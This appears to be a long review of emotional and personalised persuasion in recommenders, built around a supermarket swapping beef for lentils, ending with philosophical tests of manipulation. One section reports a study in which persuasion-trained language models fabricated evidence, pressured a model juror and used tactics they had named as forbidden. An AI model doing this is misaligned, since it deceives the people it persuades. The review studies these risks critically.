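The model's lead was statistically significant in both experiments but amounted to 0.15 to 0.3 cents per post. The human writers in the second experiment had some advantages. They wrote their tailored posts for people of their own age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and the ten most successful posts each earned their author $10. None of the human writers in either experiment was a specialist fundraiser.

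All six charities were competing for the same ten cents, so a better post could take money from another charity instead of from the participant. The experiments therefore can't show that model-written appeals increase total giving. Products on a supermarket page also compete for one place in the basket, but here every option was a cancer charity, with no counterpart to the beef.

It is also unclear whether empathy contributed much to the model's advantage. Caffier and colleagues treat empathy, moral identity and guilt as separate routes to a donation, but did not measure which of them the posts triggered. The model's posts used longer words, more moral language and a more positive tone than the human ones. They were not significantly more negative, so there is no sign that they outperformed the human ones by making people feel worse.

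Each person saw two generic posts, two tailored to their own profile and two tailored to someone else's. An older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post meant for a young, secular, left-leaning woman. In the first experiment, mismatched posts received less money, while tailored posts did no better than generic ones. In the second, tailored posts each received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for mismatched ones.

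Caffier and colleagues conclude that a mismatched message can be worse than an untailored one. The donations support this only in the first experiment, since the second experiment's figures of 11.0% and 11.1% are practically the same. In both experiments, however, people rated the model's mismatched posts as less persuasive than its generic ones. This difference did not appear for human-written posts, perhaps because the model tailored its writing more heavily, which would make a mismatch more obvious.

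### Donations are not dinners

Almost all of this evidence concerns donations, some of them hypothetical. No published experiment seems to have tested whether an empathy appeal makes people more likely to accept a substitute suggested by a recommender. The closest is the coffee and hotel experiment, in which some of the framing messages were mildly emotional, but it didn't separate the effect of emotion from that of information.

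There are good reasons to doubt that the donation results would carry over to grocery shopping. Donors give up a small part of a bonus they have just received, while a shopper has to change the dinner they were planning and perhaps explain the change to their family. A donor can also respond to an appeal once and forget about it, but someone who buys mince every week would keep seeing the same photo of a calf. The photo would presumably lose its force, or the shopper would learn to scroll past it.

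Choosing lentils over beef may save a customer money, whereas donating never does. An online supermarket could easily test the two appeals by showing some customers a picture of a calf and others a bowl of lentil bolognese, then checking what they bought and whether they came back.

### Recommenders that respond to feelings

Zhang and colleagues built an empathetic recommender that suggests films in conversation. Ordinary conversational recommenders tend to assume that users like whatever they mention, so they may respond to a complaint about *A Midsummer Night's Dream* by recommending *Romeo and Juliet*. Zhang and colleagues had a language model label the emotions in about 5,000 user messages, such as "curious", "happy" or "negative", and used these labels to train a smaller model that labelled the rest. The recommender then took account of how users felt about each film they discussed.

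This improved the recommendations slightly. The film the human recommender had suggested in the original conversation appeared in the system's top ten 22.0% of the time, compared with 21.2% for the system it was built on. The chance of ranking a film the user liked above one they didn't rose from 50.6% to 54.1%, still not much better than random guessing.

The change in tone was much larger. Zhang and colleagues trained a second part of the system on enthusiastic film reviews, so that it would express feeling when recommending films. GPT-4-turbo scored 1,000 of the responses from 0 to 9, and three people scored 200. The human raters gave the best version 7.6 for emotional persuasiveness, compared with 6.2 for the same underlying language model without this training. They also rated it higher for logic, information and lifelikeness.

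These ratings are of replies to old conversations, so they don't show whether people who talked to the system would watch what it recommended, let alone accept it in place of a film they had already chosen. The training method would also be a problem in a shop. The system learned from reviews that all gave their film ten out of ten, so it sounds delighted with whatever it recommends, and users can't judge quality from its enthusiasm. Zhang and colleagues describe its replies as including experiences and subjective viewpoints, but a supermarket's software has no experience of cooking a lentil bolognese or feeding it to children.

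A more human style may also make users more attached to a recommender system and lead them to use it more often. In *How to Design More Empathetic Recommender Systems in Social Media*, Bonenberger, Graf-Drasch and Lanzl (2022) criticise social media recommenders for putting engagement and profit above users' well-being, but also argue that companies would benefit from more empathetic ones because people would use social media more often and for longer. They developed six design principles, drawing on twelve interviews with designers, social media experts, psychologists and users.

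Offering companies a commercial reason to treat users better makes sense, but a kinder recommender could leave people worse off if it keeps them on social media longer and time spent there is part of what harms them. A company that judged the redesign by usage would count the extra time as a success.

In a follow-up, *Design Knowledge for Sensitive Social Media Recommender Systems*, Bonenberger and Zeller-Lanzl (2025) call such systems "sensitive" and make well-being the stated aim. They evaluated the idea through a literature review, interviews, a focus group and a customer-satisfaction survey. These methods can show which features people want, but not whether the features would make anyone feel better after a month.

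### Reading a mood to time an offer

A system that can detect people's feelings can also time its recommendations to them. In a chapter of *Recommender Systems* (2023), edited by Genovesi, Kaesling and Robbins, Karina Grisse discusses reports that platforms can infer stress, insecurity or inattention in real time from people's posts, behaviour, tone of voice, or mouse and eye movements. A platform could then offer a meditation app to someone who is stressed, or overpriced cosmetics to a teenage girl who feels insecure. Pereira and Rodrigues (2025), in *Emotion Recognition Technology and Fundamental Rights*, raise similar concerns about entertainment platforms and cite a Spotify patent for identifying users' tastes from an audio signal, though a patent is not evidence that the company uses the technology. The EU's ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education, as Future of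 Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains, so it would not stop a supermarket from using the technology on its customers.

Grisse worries that the platform picks the moment when the person is least able to think the offer over. She doubts that disclosure would fix this. Telling someone "we recommend this mascara because you feel insecure" reveals what triggered the offer but not why the trigger is useful to the seller. No company would want to write a full disclosure, which would add that insecure people are more likely to buy on impulse and accept the seller's price.

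A nudge can be manipulative even when its aim is prosocial. Suppose a supermarket learns that tired shoppers accept almost any swap, so it suggests lentils only in the late evening. The climate benefits, but the shopper agreed because they were too tired to refuse.

The reply is that feelings are often good reasons. Grisse herself accepts that it is reasonable to choose music by mood, and that a platform that helps with this is acting in the user's interest. A tired shopper may be better off with a ten-minute dinner. Someone who feels uneasy on seeing the calf may be responding to a fact about beef that they normally avoid thinking about. If so, an offer made then reaches them while they are paying attention to something that matters to them.

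Farina's *From knowing too little to knowing too much* shows why this reply doesn't settle the matter. If emotions play a part in reasoning, then software that reads them accurately can interfere with reasoning, so the importance of emotion is also what makes the technology dangerous. Whether a particular emotional appeal counts as manipulation depends partly on which account of manipulation one accepts.

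What a feeling is about seems to matter a lot. Unease about cattle farming is relevant to choosing between beef and lentils, but stress about work is relevant only as a reason to want something quick. Software that detects a tense voice or hesitant mouse movements can't easily distinguish the two, and the shopper may just be trying to remember whether there is pasta at home. A supermarket that wants to help tired customers could offer a "ready in ten minutes" filter for them to select, so it doesn't have to guess how they feel.

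## Matching the appeal to the user

An appeal that persuades most shoppers can put others off. Kaptein and Eckles (2012), in *Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion*, showed people the same influence strategies repeatedly to estimate how each strategy affected each person. For many participants the estimated effect was negative, even when the strategy worked on average. The pattern held over three weekly sessions, so passing moods can't explain it. Personality questionnaires accounted for only a small part of the variation. Kaptein and van Halteren (2012), summarizing this work in *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, report that an appeal to authority may backfire for up to 35% of people.

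A supermarket could respond by keeping a persuasion profile of each shopper, a set of estimates of how well different appeals work on that person. *Personalizing persuasive technologies* (2015) distinguishes profiles based on questionnaires from those based on behaviour. Behaviour looks like the better source because the questionnaires explained so little and few shoppers would fill one in.

A persuasion profile records which kinds of appeal work on someone, such as a tendency to follow experts, rather than their tastes. Kaptein and van Halteren point out that influence strategies concern how a request is made, whatever the request is for. A profile that a supermarket built while promoting lentils could therefore help it sell whisky.

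### The learning loop

Kaptein and van Halteren describe a method that builds the profile while using it. For each appeal, the supermarket starts with μ, the share of all shoppers who accept it, and M, the weight to give that average. For each shopper, it then counts n, the number of times it has shown them the appeal, and k, the number of times they accepted.

1. When the shopper adds beef mince to the basket, look up n and k for every appeal.
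2. For each appeal, draw a random number from the distribution Beta(k + Mμ, n − k + M(1 − μ)), which describes the plausible acceptance rates given the evidence so far.
3. Show the appeal with the highest draw.
4. Record whether the shopper accepts the swap.
5. Add 1 to n, add 1 to k if the shopper accepted, and return to step 1 next time.

The best estimate of an appeal's acceptance rate for this shopper is (k + Mμ)/(n + M). Suppose 24% of all shoppers accept a factual appeal (μ), the weight given to that average (M) is 10, and this shopper has accepted the appeal three times (k) out of five (n). The estimate is (3 + 2.4)/15, or 36%. It is well below the shopper's own rate of 60% because five offers are not much evidence.

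The random draw stops the system from settling on one appeal too early. An appeal the shopper has seen only twice has a wide range of plausible rates, so it will sometimes get the highest draw and be shown again. As evidence accumulates, the ranges narrow and the system picks the most effective appeal nearly every time.

The objective is to maximise the expected number of acceptances,

E[Σ yₜ],

where yₜ is 1 if the shopper accepts the offer at time t and 0 otherwise. In the long run this means showing each user u the appeal a with the highest P(accept | u, a). Nothing in the objective depends on why the shopper accepted.

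### A field trial with fitness trackers

Kaptein and van Halteren tested the loop on 1,129 users of a commercial fitness service. Users wore an activity monitor and had to connect it to a computer to upload their data. Those who hadn't connected it for three days received an email reminder, and another after six days. A reminder counted as a success if the user connected the monitor within 24 hours of opening the email.

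One group always got a plain reminder. Another got reminders that cited experts, the kind people had rated most motivating in a pretest. A third got a random rotation of plain reminders and appeals to authority, scarcity and what other users did. For the fourth group, the loop chose among the same messages.

| Group | Successful reminders | Users who dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reminder | 28.5% | 25.1% |
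| Appeal to authority | 24.2% | 26.0% |
| Random rotation | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Learning loop | 26.3% | 18.9% |

The plain reminder had the highest success rate, but neither column shows a statistically significant difference between the groups overall. The evidence for the loop comes from a statistical model of how quickly the reminders lost their effect. The effect faded significantly more slowly with the loop than with the plain reminder or the appeal to authority, but not significantly more slowly than with random rotation (p = 0.13). The model also gives all four groups the same starting point, which makes its comparison of these rates harder to trust.

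The loop had little data, since the average user received only about nine reminders. A shopper who buys mince every week would provide far more. Still, the trial is not good evidence that profiles would work much better for a supermarket than simply varying its messages.

### How a well-meant loop ends up using guilt

Suppose the supermarket tests two appeals for lentils. The factual appeal gives the carbon saving, and the guilt appeal reads "Do you really want to be part of the problem?" In this invented example, shoppers accept the factual appeal 24% of the time and later regret 10% of those swaps. They accept the guilt appeal 30% of the time and later regret 40% of those swaps.

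| Per 100 offers | Factual appeal | Guilt appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 24 | **30** |
| Accepted and later regretted | 2.4 | 12 |
| Accepted without regret | **21.6** | 18 |

A loop that maximises acceptance will choose guilt, and one that counts only acceptances without regret will choose the facts. More generally, the supermarket could maximise

acceptance rate × (1 − c × regret rate),

where c is the cost of a regretted swap relative to the value of an accepted one. Guilt wins while c is below 0.625, and the facts win above that.

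A supermarket can end up making people feel guilty without anyone there intending it. Somebody may have included the guilt appeal as one of several to try, hoping to help the climate. The software records acceptance at once, but customers may not regret their choice until after dinner, and the supermarket will learn about that only if it asks them.

Personalisation can make matters worse by directing guilt appeals at the people most likely to give in to them. Suppose the 30% average comes from two equal groups, one that accepts guilt appeals 50% of the time and another that accepts them 10% of the time. The loop will learn to send guilt appeals only to the first group and facts to the second, which raises overall acceptance to 37%.

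Penalising regret may not protect them. If the first group also regrets 40% of its swaps, it makes 30 unregretted swaps per 100 guilt appeals, compared with 21.6 for the facts. A loop that gives no credit for regretted swaps would therefore still send these people guilt appeals. The supermarket would have to set c at about 1.5 or more for the loop to send them the facts instead.

### When a language model writes the appeals

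The loop above can only choose from messages somebody has already written. A language model that writes its own messages and trains on the results can discover new tactics, including dishonest ones.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to act as prosecutors, using 1,121 historical cases from London's Old Bailey court. Another model played the juror and gave its probability of convicting after each of three exchanges. The prosecutors' reward was the change in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

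Training raised the average shift the smaller model produced in an initially sceptical juror from 0.49 to 0.86. After training, the models also made up more than six pieces of evidence per case, up from about one, and put more pressure on the juror to change its mind. Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with large shifts, but the reward didn't depend on whether a tactic was honest. The trained models also made up more facts in tasks they hadn't trained on, including playing a nutritionist advising a patient.

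Telling the models which tactics were acceptable helped at first, but the effect wore off during training. Sometimes a model identified a tactic as forbidden in its written reasoning, then used it in its message to the juror. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each type of misaligned tactic worked better. It cut the number of such tactics by more than half, but the models' persuasiveness then improved by only about 27%.

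The same model played the juror, identified the misaligned tactics and applied the penalty, so the prosecutors may partly have learned to avoid the tactics it was good at detecting. It is also unclear how many of these tactics would work on people. The same doubt applies to *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025), in which a model learned to choose among 11 strategies, including flattery and withholding information, from comparisons between messages that persuaded another model and messages that failed.

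The evidence from people is less dramatic. *Persuasion for Good* (2019) examined conversations in which one person asked another for a donation and found signs that the best strategy depended on the listener's psychology. In the more recent donation experiments by Caffier and colleagues, tailored posts beat generic ones in only one of two studies.

### Simulated shoppers with personalities

In *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on Conversational Recommender Systems*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) had one language model play a user with particular tastes and a high or low level of each of the "Big Five" personality traits. A second model tried to persuade that user to accept a film chosen in advance. It could use six strategies: credible facts, authority, social proof, emotion, relevance to the user's tastes and logical argument.

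These strategies raised acceptance of the target film among simulated users from 43% to 49%. In a version about food, acceptance rose from 40% to 50%. The table shows how acceptance of the film varied with each trait.

| Trait | Without persuasion (high / low) | With persuasion (high / low) |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 45.2% / 42.4% | 49.1% / 48.2% |
| Conscientiousness | 44.0% / 42.8% | 47.9% / 49.1% |
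| Extraversion | 44.6% / 42.0% | 49.4% / 48.1% |
| Agreeableness | 46.5% / 41.6% | 49.9% / 47.7% |
| Neuroticism | 40.5% / 43.6% | 48.0% / 48.6% |

Agreeable users accepted most often. But when the system tried to persuade users, personality hardly mattered: acceptance rates for those high and low in a trait never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues call emotion the most effective strategy for every personality. Their evidence is that the system used it most often, but that may only reflect the underlying model's tendency to choose it. They don't report how often each strategy succeeded with each trait, which a supermarket would need to know to match appeals to shoppers.

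Simulated users also differ from real people. The researchers told them to act as if they knew little about the films and could learn about them only from the recommender, whereas our shopper has eaten lentils before. And a simulated user never has to watch the film, so it can't regret accepting the recommendation.

### Changing what the shopper wants

A system that deals with someone for months can also raise its acceptance rate by changing that person's preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) explains that a recommender maximising engagement over a long period has an incentive to move users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, for example because more items suit them. The usual measures don't distinguish a user who has come to like what the system offers from one who liked it from the start.

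Carroll and colleagues propose comparing the user's preferences with "safe" ones, such as those the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random. If uₜ stands for the user's actual preferences at time t, sₜ for the safe ones and xₜ for the item the user chose, the distance between them is

D = Σ E[value of xₜ under uₜ − value of xₜ under sₜ].

Suppose our shopper values plant mince at 0.8 after a year of appeals, but would have valued it at 0.5 after a year of random suggestions. Each pack then adds 0.3 to D. A designer can train the system to keep D small.

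In a simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards a single point. It scored 35% worse on the researchers' measure than a recommender that considered only the user's next choice, which scored 40% worse than one with the penalty. Carroll and colleagues note that nobody has yet measured how far real recommenders manipulate preferences.

The penalty is awkward for prosocial nudging, because the supermarket may want shoppers to come to like lentils. D is the same whether a shopper discovered a good recipe or got worn down by a year of guilt. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless systems, since no list of safe changes can be complete. A supermarket could use D to find changes that need a closer look, but somebody would still have to decide which were acceptable.

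### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

If a system learns by itself to use guilt, it is not obvious whether anyone has manipulated the shopper. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines manipulation that designers did not intend, and finds that definitions of manipulation draw on four dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | The guilt appeal |
|---|---|---|
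| Incentive | Does influencing the user increase the system's reward? | Yes, because every accepted swap counts |
| Intent | Does the system reason or plan about how its behaviour serves its objective? | Doubtful, since the loop only compares acceptance rates |
| Covertness | How unaware is the user of the way the system is influencing them? | The shopper sees the message but not the profile behind it |
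| Harm | Would the user have been better off without it? | Perhaps, for those who regret the swap |

Carroll and colleagues don't combine incentive, covertness and harm into a single test, and each is hard to apply. A system can have an incentive to influence people and never act on it. Asking people whether they noticed an influence may prompt them to say yes. Measuring harm means comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the influence, which nobody observes.

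Intent is the hardest to apply to the loop. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring it from the designers' aims, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects. The supermarket would have a weak excuse under the last standard, because anyone who includes a guilt appeal in the test and rewards only acceptance can foresee that the software may select it.

Covertness as a test for manipulation has a different weakness. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) note in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that guilt trips are a classic form of manipulation even though they aren't necessarily hidden. Our shopper can see that the message is meant to make them feel bad, but not that the system chose it because guilt had worked on them before.

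### Wanting to want lentils

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, gives another reason to distrust acceptance as a measure of success. Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Brown distinguishes first-order desires (what we want) from second-order desires (what we want to want). Our shopper may want beef but wish they didn't.

Brown argues that recommenders frustrate second-order desires by design, because they learn from behaviour that reveals little about those desires. Someone who stops at a video for twelve seconds may have enjoyed it, hated it or turned away to talk to their spouse. Similarly, a shopper who buys beef may love it or may be trying to give it up. One who accepts lentils after a guilt appeal may have welcomed the push or just wanted the prompt to go away.

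The argument gives some support to prosocial nudging, because buying beef doesn't prove that a shopper would object to eating less of it. But the argument doesn't show that the shopper wants to eat less beef, and the supermarket can't tell from their purchases.

Brown writes mainly about social media, where much of the data comes from barely conscious behaviour. Putting mince in a basket is more deliberate than pausing at a video. Some behaviour also reveals second-order desires quite well. In an experiment Brown cites, 78% of participants set binding limits on their own screen time without any reward. A shopper who switches on a "less meat" filter reveals a similar desire. Brown's argument therefore applies best to passive signals, and less well to behaviour in general.

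Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, offer a way to put a similar distinction into a formula. Each item has an enrichment value, which is what the user really wants to get from it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate pull. People choose the item with the highest

w × enrichment + (1 − w) × temptation.

People also rate items by this formula, but with a larger w, because rating gives them more time to reflect. Suppose beef has an enrichment of 0.4 and a temptation of 0.9, and lentils have 0.7 and 0.3. If w is 0.3 when people choose, beef scores 0.75 and lentils score 0.42. If w is 0.8 when they rate, beef scores 0.50 and lentils score 0.62. By comparing what people choose with how they rate it afterwards, a system can try to estimate each item's enrichment and temptation.

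The larger w for ratings is an assumption, though a plausible one. Anwar and colleagues also warn against simply recommending the most enriching items, because people may not get round to them. One of the researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. Their system therefore maximises the enrichment of what people actually consume. It has no term for benefits to anyone else, so a supermarket would have to add climate benefits separately.

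### Limits on the loop

The simplest safeguard is to limit the loop to a fixed set of appeals that people have checked. If the set contains no guilt appeals, the loop can't learn to use them. A language model could still draft new messages for a person to approve. Instructions in a prompt are a poor substitute for that approval, since the model prosecutors kept using tactics after being told they were forbidden.

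A penalty for regret also helps, but the supermarket has to ask people about regret and choose a value for c. As the two-group example shows, a penalty that works for the average shopper can still let the system send guilt appeals to the most susceptible shoppers.

They need a separate rule against targeting people by vulnerability, whatever the law on profiling allows. Banning data about stress or tiredness would not be enough, because the loop can detect that guilt works on someone from just a record of which messages they accepted. To follow the rule, the supermarket would have to restrict what it personalises. It could match the subject of a factual appeal to the shopper's interests, such as health or animals, but could not choose the kind of pressure to suit their weaknesses.

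Shoppers could also choose the appeal themselves. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a paper about robots, distinguishes customisation, in which the user sets the options, from personalisation, in which the system infers them. A supermarket could ask once whether a shopper wants to hear about carbon, health, animals or none of these. Customisation takes effort, and Brown concedes that people often ignore the controls platforms already offer. For shoppers who never choose, the supermarket could vary its approved appeals at random. Random selection did about as well as the learning loop in the fitness trial, and it doesn't require a persuasion profile.

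## Ethical tests for telling a nudge from manipulation

Philosophers have proposed several tests for manipulation, which give different results for some fairly ordinary messages. The four supermarket prompts below show where the results differ. Each prompt recommends plant mince when a shopper adds beef to the basket, and the shopper can close it with one tap on "No thanks".

- The carbon label reads "Beef mince: 10 kg of CO₂. Plant mince: 1 kg." Both figures are true.
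- The norm message reads "Most shoppers who bought this pasta sauce chose plant mince." This is also true.
- The picture is a real photo of a frightened calf in a slaughterhouse. The supermarket tried 20 pictures and kept the one that sold the most plant mince.
- The false claim reads "Our own-brand plant mince is carbon neutral." It isn't, and the supermarket is promoting it because it earns a higher margin than beef.

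The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) separates the question of what manipulation is from when and why it is wrong. Most of the tests address only the first question, so an offer can count as manipulation and still be justified, at least in principle.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand their own decision. People can allow for influences they know about, so neither open persuasion nor open coercion is manipulation on this account.

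Two of their examples closely resemble a supermarket's tools. They don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, because labels encourage people to slow down and think. But they consider putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly manipulative, because it is meant to work outside people's awareness and exploits a bias.

The carbon label passes for the same reason as a nutrition label, but even a true label could fail if it were shown only to exhausted shoppers. That looks similar to a case Susser and colleagues would condemn, in which a psychiatrist advertises to people with suspected depression only at the times of day when they feel worst. The false claim fails because they treat deception as a kind of covert influence. The norm message is less clear. They list telling people what others have chosen as a way to exploit a bias, but a shopper can easily see what the message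 is for, so it probably passes.

The picture isn't hidden, but many typical cases of manipulation aren't either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teenager who openly nags a parent for a new phone. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, which can work even on buyers who know the trick, and a website that makes cancelling a subscription exhausting.

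Susser and colleagues reply that people who seem to be using guilt or temptation openly have usually tried and failed to hide it, and that a target who notices the pressure can weigh it like any other consideration. That may be true of some guilt trips. But the teenager isn't trying to hide anything, and a user who notices that a cancellation page is tedious still has to complete it to cancel.

It is also unclear what has to be hidden for influence to count as manipulation. Klenk mentions the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism and the way the influence came about. Our shopper can see the picture and guess its purpose, but doesn't know that 19 others were tested and rejected. If hiding those tests counted as manipulation, much commercial web design would count too.

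Some philosophers say that manipulation requires hiding one's intentions rather than the influence itself. By this test, even the true carbon label could count as manipulation if the supermarket presented it as a public service but was after the higher margin on plant mince. The nagging teenager is a problem for this test too.

### Bypassing or undercutting reason

Another idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Taken literally, this covers subliminal messages but almost none of the ways a supermarket influences shoppers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy opens with ten everyday tactics, including guilt trips and nagging, and finds that none of them completely bypasses the target's reasoning. But if any non-rational influence counts, the idea covers far too much, including graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

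The literal version also gives the wrong answer about the false claim. A shopper who wants to cut emissions, and buys the plant mince because they believe it is carbon neutral, is reasoning well, but from a false premise that the supermarket gave them. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, raises a related worry. Many mental shortcuts are good rules to reason with, so people can reason well while being nudged. But a designer can exploit this by relying on people to guide themselves towards the designer's own ends.

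Several philosophers therefore ask instead whether an influence damages the target's reasoning. Jason Hanna holds that manipulation uses non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. Massimo Renzo holds that it exploits people's ability to respond to reasons in order to make them respond badly. The false claim counts as manipulation on both accounts.

These accounts still have to explain which reasons count, and the answer matters for prosocial nudges. If only the shopper's own interests count, the picture distracts them from choosing a good dinner. If moral reasons count too, the calf's suffering is a reason not to buy beef, and the picture might help a shopper who normally avoids thinking about slaughterhouses to reason better.

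### Trickery and misplaced attention

In 1996, the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that manipulating people means trying to lead them astray. As Werner (2024) explains in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, Noggle pictures a person's beliefs, desires and emotions as levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should fit what the person believes they have reason to do, and emotions should draw attention to whatever matters most in the situation. A manipulator intentionally moves a lever away from its ideal setting, or stops it from getting there.

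The false claim clearly fails. The norm message passes, but it might not if it were based only on shoppers who had opened the plant mince page. If the supermarket picked that group to make plant mince seem more popular than it is, it would be using a true statement to try to create a false belief.

Noggle applies the account to attention in *Manipulation, salience, and nudges*. Making a fact more noticeable is manipulative if it makes the fact seem more important to the decision than it is, but highlighting something true and important is not manipulative. A carbon figure in the same type size as the price should pass this test, while the same figure flashing in red across the whole screen might fail. Even a modest label favours some considerations, since the supermarket chose to show carbon and not salt or protein. But no label can include everything, so leaving something out can't by itself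 make a label manipulative.

For Noggle, the ideals that matter are the influencer's own. He compares manipulation to lying, because someone who says something false but believes it isn't lying. Whether the picture is manipulative therefore depends on what the supermarket's managers believe. They are not manipulating anyone if they think a calf's fear deserves that much distress, but they are if they think the distress is excessive though good for sales.

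Werner objects with the example of Egon, who thinks that other people's beliefs and feelings are ideal whenever they serve his own interests. On the view Werner is criticizing, Egon could deceive people and play on their emotions without manipulating them. The comparison with lying partly answers this objection, because a sincere person can still be reckless or cruel, but it is hard to believe that Egon isn't manipulative.

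An objective standard would resolve the Egon case, but Noggle doubts that there is one for emotions, because reasonable people often disagree about what deserves anger or shame. They disagree about meat, for example, so anyone applying an objective standard would have to decide how upset people ought to be about slaughterhouses before judging whether the picture was manipulative.

Nagging is a separate difficulty because it needn't create a false belief or misplaced feeling. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), Noggle answers that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, or against their own better judgement. On his account, manipulation in general is an attempt to get someone to make a mistake. This covers a shopper who still thinks beef is the better choice but gives in to the 17th prompt to choose lentils, but not one who accepts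 the lentils to make the prompts stop, since that may be a sensible decision.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk looks instead at why the influencer chose a method. On this account, influence is manipulative when it aims to have some effect but the influencer didn't choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the target. A company that uses a recommender to show whatever holds people's attention is manipulating them, even if nobody there wants to mislead anyone.

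This suits automated systems, which may have no intentions at all. Some web tools compare several designs and automatically adopt the most successful one, which may be a dark pattern. The person who switched the tool on never meant to trick anyone, so it is hard to call the result trickery, but they also didn't care how the design worked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the similar option of blaming designers who took too little care to prevent manipulation.

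Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* proposes testing for indifference by asking whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons. If not, the influencer is manipulating. A method reveals reasons if it helps people recognise them and act on them. Both arguments and emotions can do this, so a picture can be upsetting and still pass the test. The supermarket's picture fails because the supermarket would have used any picture that sold as much plant mince, whether or not it showed shoppers anything relevant.

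By the same reasoning, the carbon label is manipulative if the supermarket uses it only because it increases sales of plant mince, even though shoppers learn something true and useful. Klenk accepts this kind of result, as in the case of a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about it at all.

That seems too strict, because most shops judge their messages by what they sell and so would be manipulating their customers nearly all the time. Klenk recognises a similar risk that all generative AI systems would count as manipulative, which would make the word useless for telling good systems from bad.

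Most of the problem would go away if the software could use only messages that people had approved because they gave shoppers a relevant reason. The label would pass, and the picture might too if someone had approved it as a fair portrayal of how calves die.

The same picture can pass or fail depending on how the supermarket chose it, even though the shopper can't tell the difference. The choice matters because the shopper will see hundreds of messages from this supermarket, and if it doesn't care whether they are relevant, some will eventually be misleading.

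### Publicity and refusal

Thaler and Sunstein, borrowing from the political philosopher John Rawls, proposed a publicity test, under which a government should not use a nudge that it could not or would not defend openly to its citizens. The supermarket could defend the carbon label to its customers, and probably the norm message. It would be less willing to tell them that it had tried 20 pictures of calves and kept the one that upset people enough to make them buy plant mince. The false claim fails the test because the supermarket would have to admit that it was false.

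The test depends heavily on who hears the defence and how easily the company is embarrassed. Animal-rights campaigners might applaud the picture, and a shameless company could defend almost anything. Publishing the nudges would be better than imagining a defence of them. The supermarket could list every kind of nudge it uses, with the reason for each, so that critics could reply. Few customers would read the list, but journalists and campaigners might.

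Ease of refusal is a natural test for people who think of manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who wrote one of the first philosophical accounts of manipulation, give the example of a doctor who will clearly be upset if a patient refuses a drug, which makes refusing awkward but still possible.

All four prompts close with one tap, so they all pass if only physical effort counts. If guilt counts too, the picture may fail, but so might the carbon label, since learning about beef's emissions can also make people less comfortable buying it. It would be more sensible to count only the discomfort that goes beyond what the facts justify, although this means deciding how much discomfort they justify, as with Noggle's levers.

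Shoppers can refuse the false claim as easily as the others, but a "No thanks" button can't protect those who believe it, because they don't know they have a reason to refuse.

### The four offers compared

In this table, "pass" means that the offer does not count as manipulation or, for the last two tests, that it meets the standard.

| Test | Carbon label | Norm message | Picture | False claim |
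|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Pass | Probably pass | Depends on what must be hidden | Fail |
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Undercutting reason | Pass | Pass if popularity is relevant | Depends on whether moral reasons count | Fail |
| Trickery | Pass | Pass | Depends on what the managers believe | Fail |
| Indifference | Pass if chosen to inform | Pass if chosen to inform | Fail | Fail |
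| Publicity | Pass | Pass | Probably fail | Fail |
| Ease of refusal | Pass | Pass | Depends on whether guilt is a cost | Pass |

The false claim is the worst of the four offers, yet it passes two of the tests, so neither of those tests is enough by itself. The picture causes the most disagreement, because it is visible and true but the supermarket chose it for a bad reason. It tends to do better on tests about the shopper's awareness or the "No thanks" button than on tests about the supermarket's motives.

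A cautious supermarket could reject any offer that fails even one test. Klenk argues against such combined definitions because they inherit the mistakes of each part. They also group together problems that need different solutions. For example, a disclaimer can help with hidden influence but not with pressure.

Other philosophers doubt that a precise definition of manipulation is possible or necessary. Shlomo Cohen thinks manipulation is a cluster of features, such as exploiting weaknesses and being hard to see through, with no sharp boundary. Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the specific feature that worries people and asking whether influence with that feature is a problem.

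Barnhill's approach seems the most practical for a supermarket because its managers don't have to decide whether the picture is manipulation. They can still see what is wrong with choosing it purely by sales and not checking whether it is typical of how farms and slaughterhouses treat cattle.

### No ranking is neutral

Silent reordering worked better than labels in one trial and better than swap offers in another, but it is harder to defend than an honest label. It is the online version of rearranging food in a cafeteria, which Susser and colleagues consider plausibly manipulative and Klenk also treats as manipulation. Shoppers can easily scroll past the lentils, but they don't know that the supermarket deliberately put them first.

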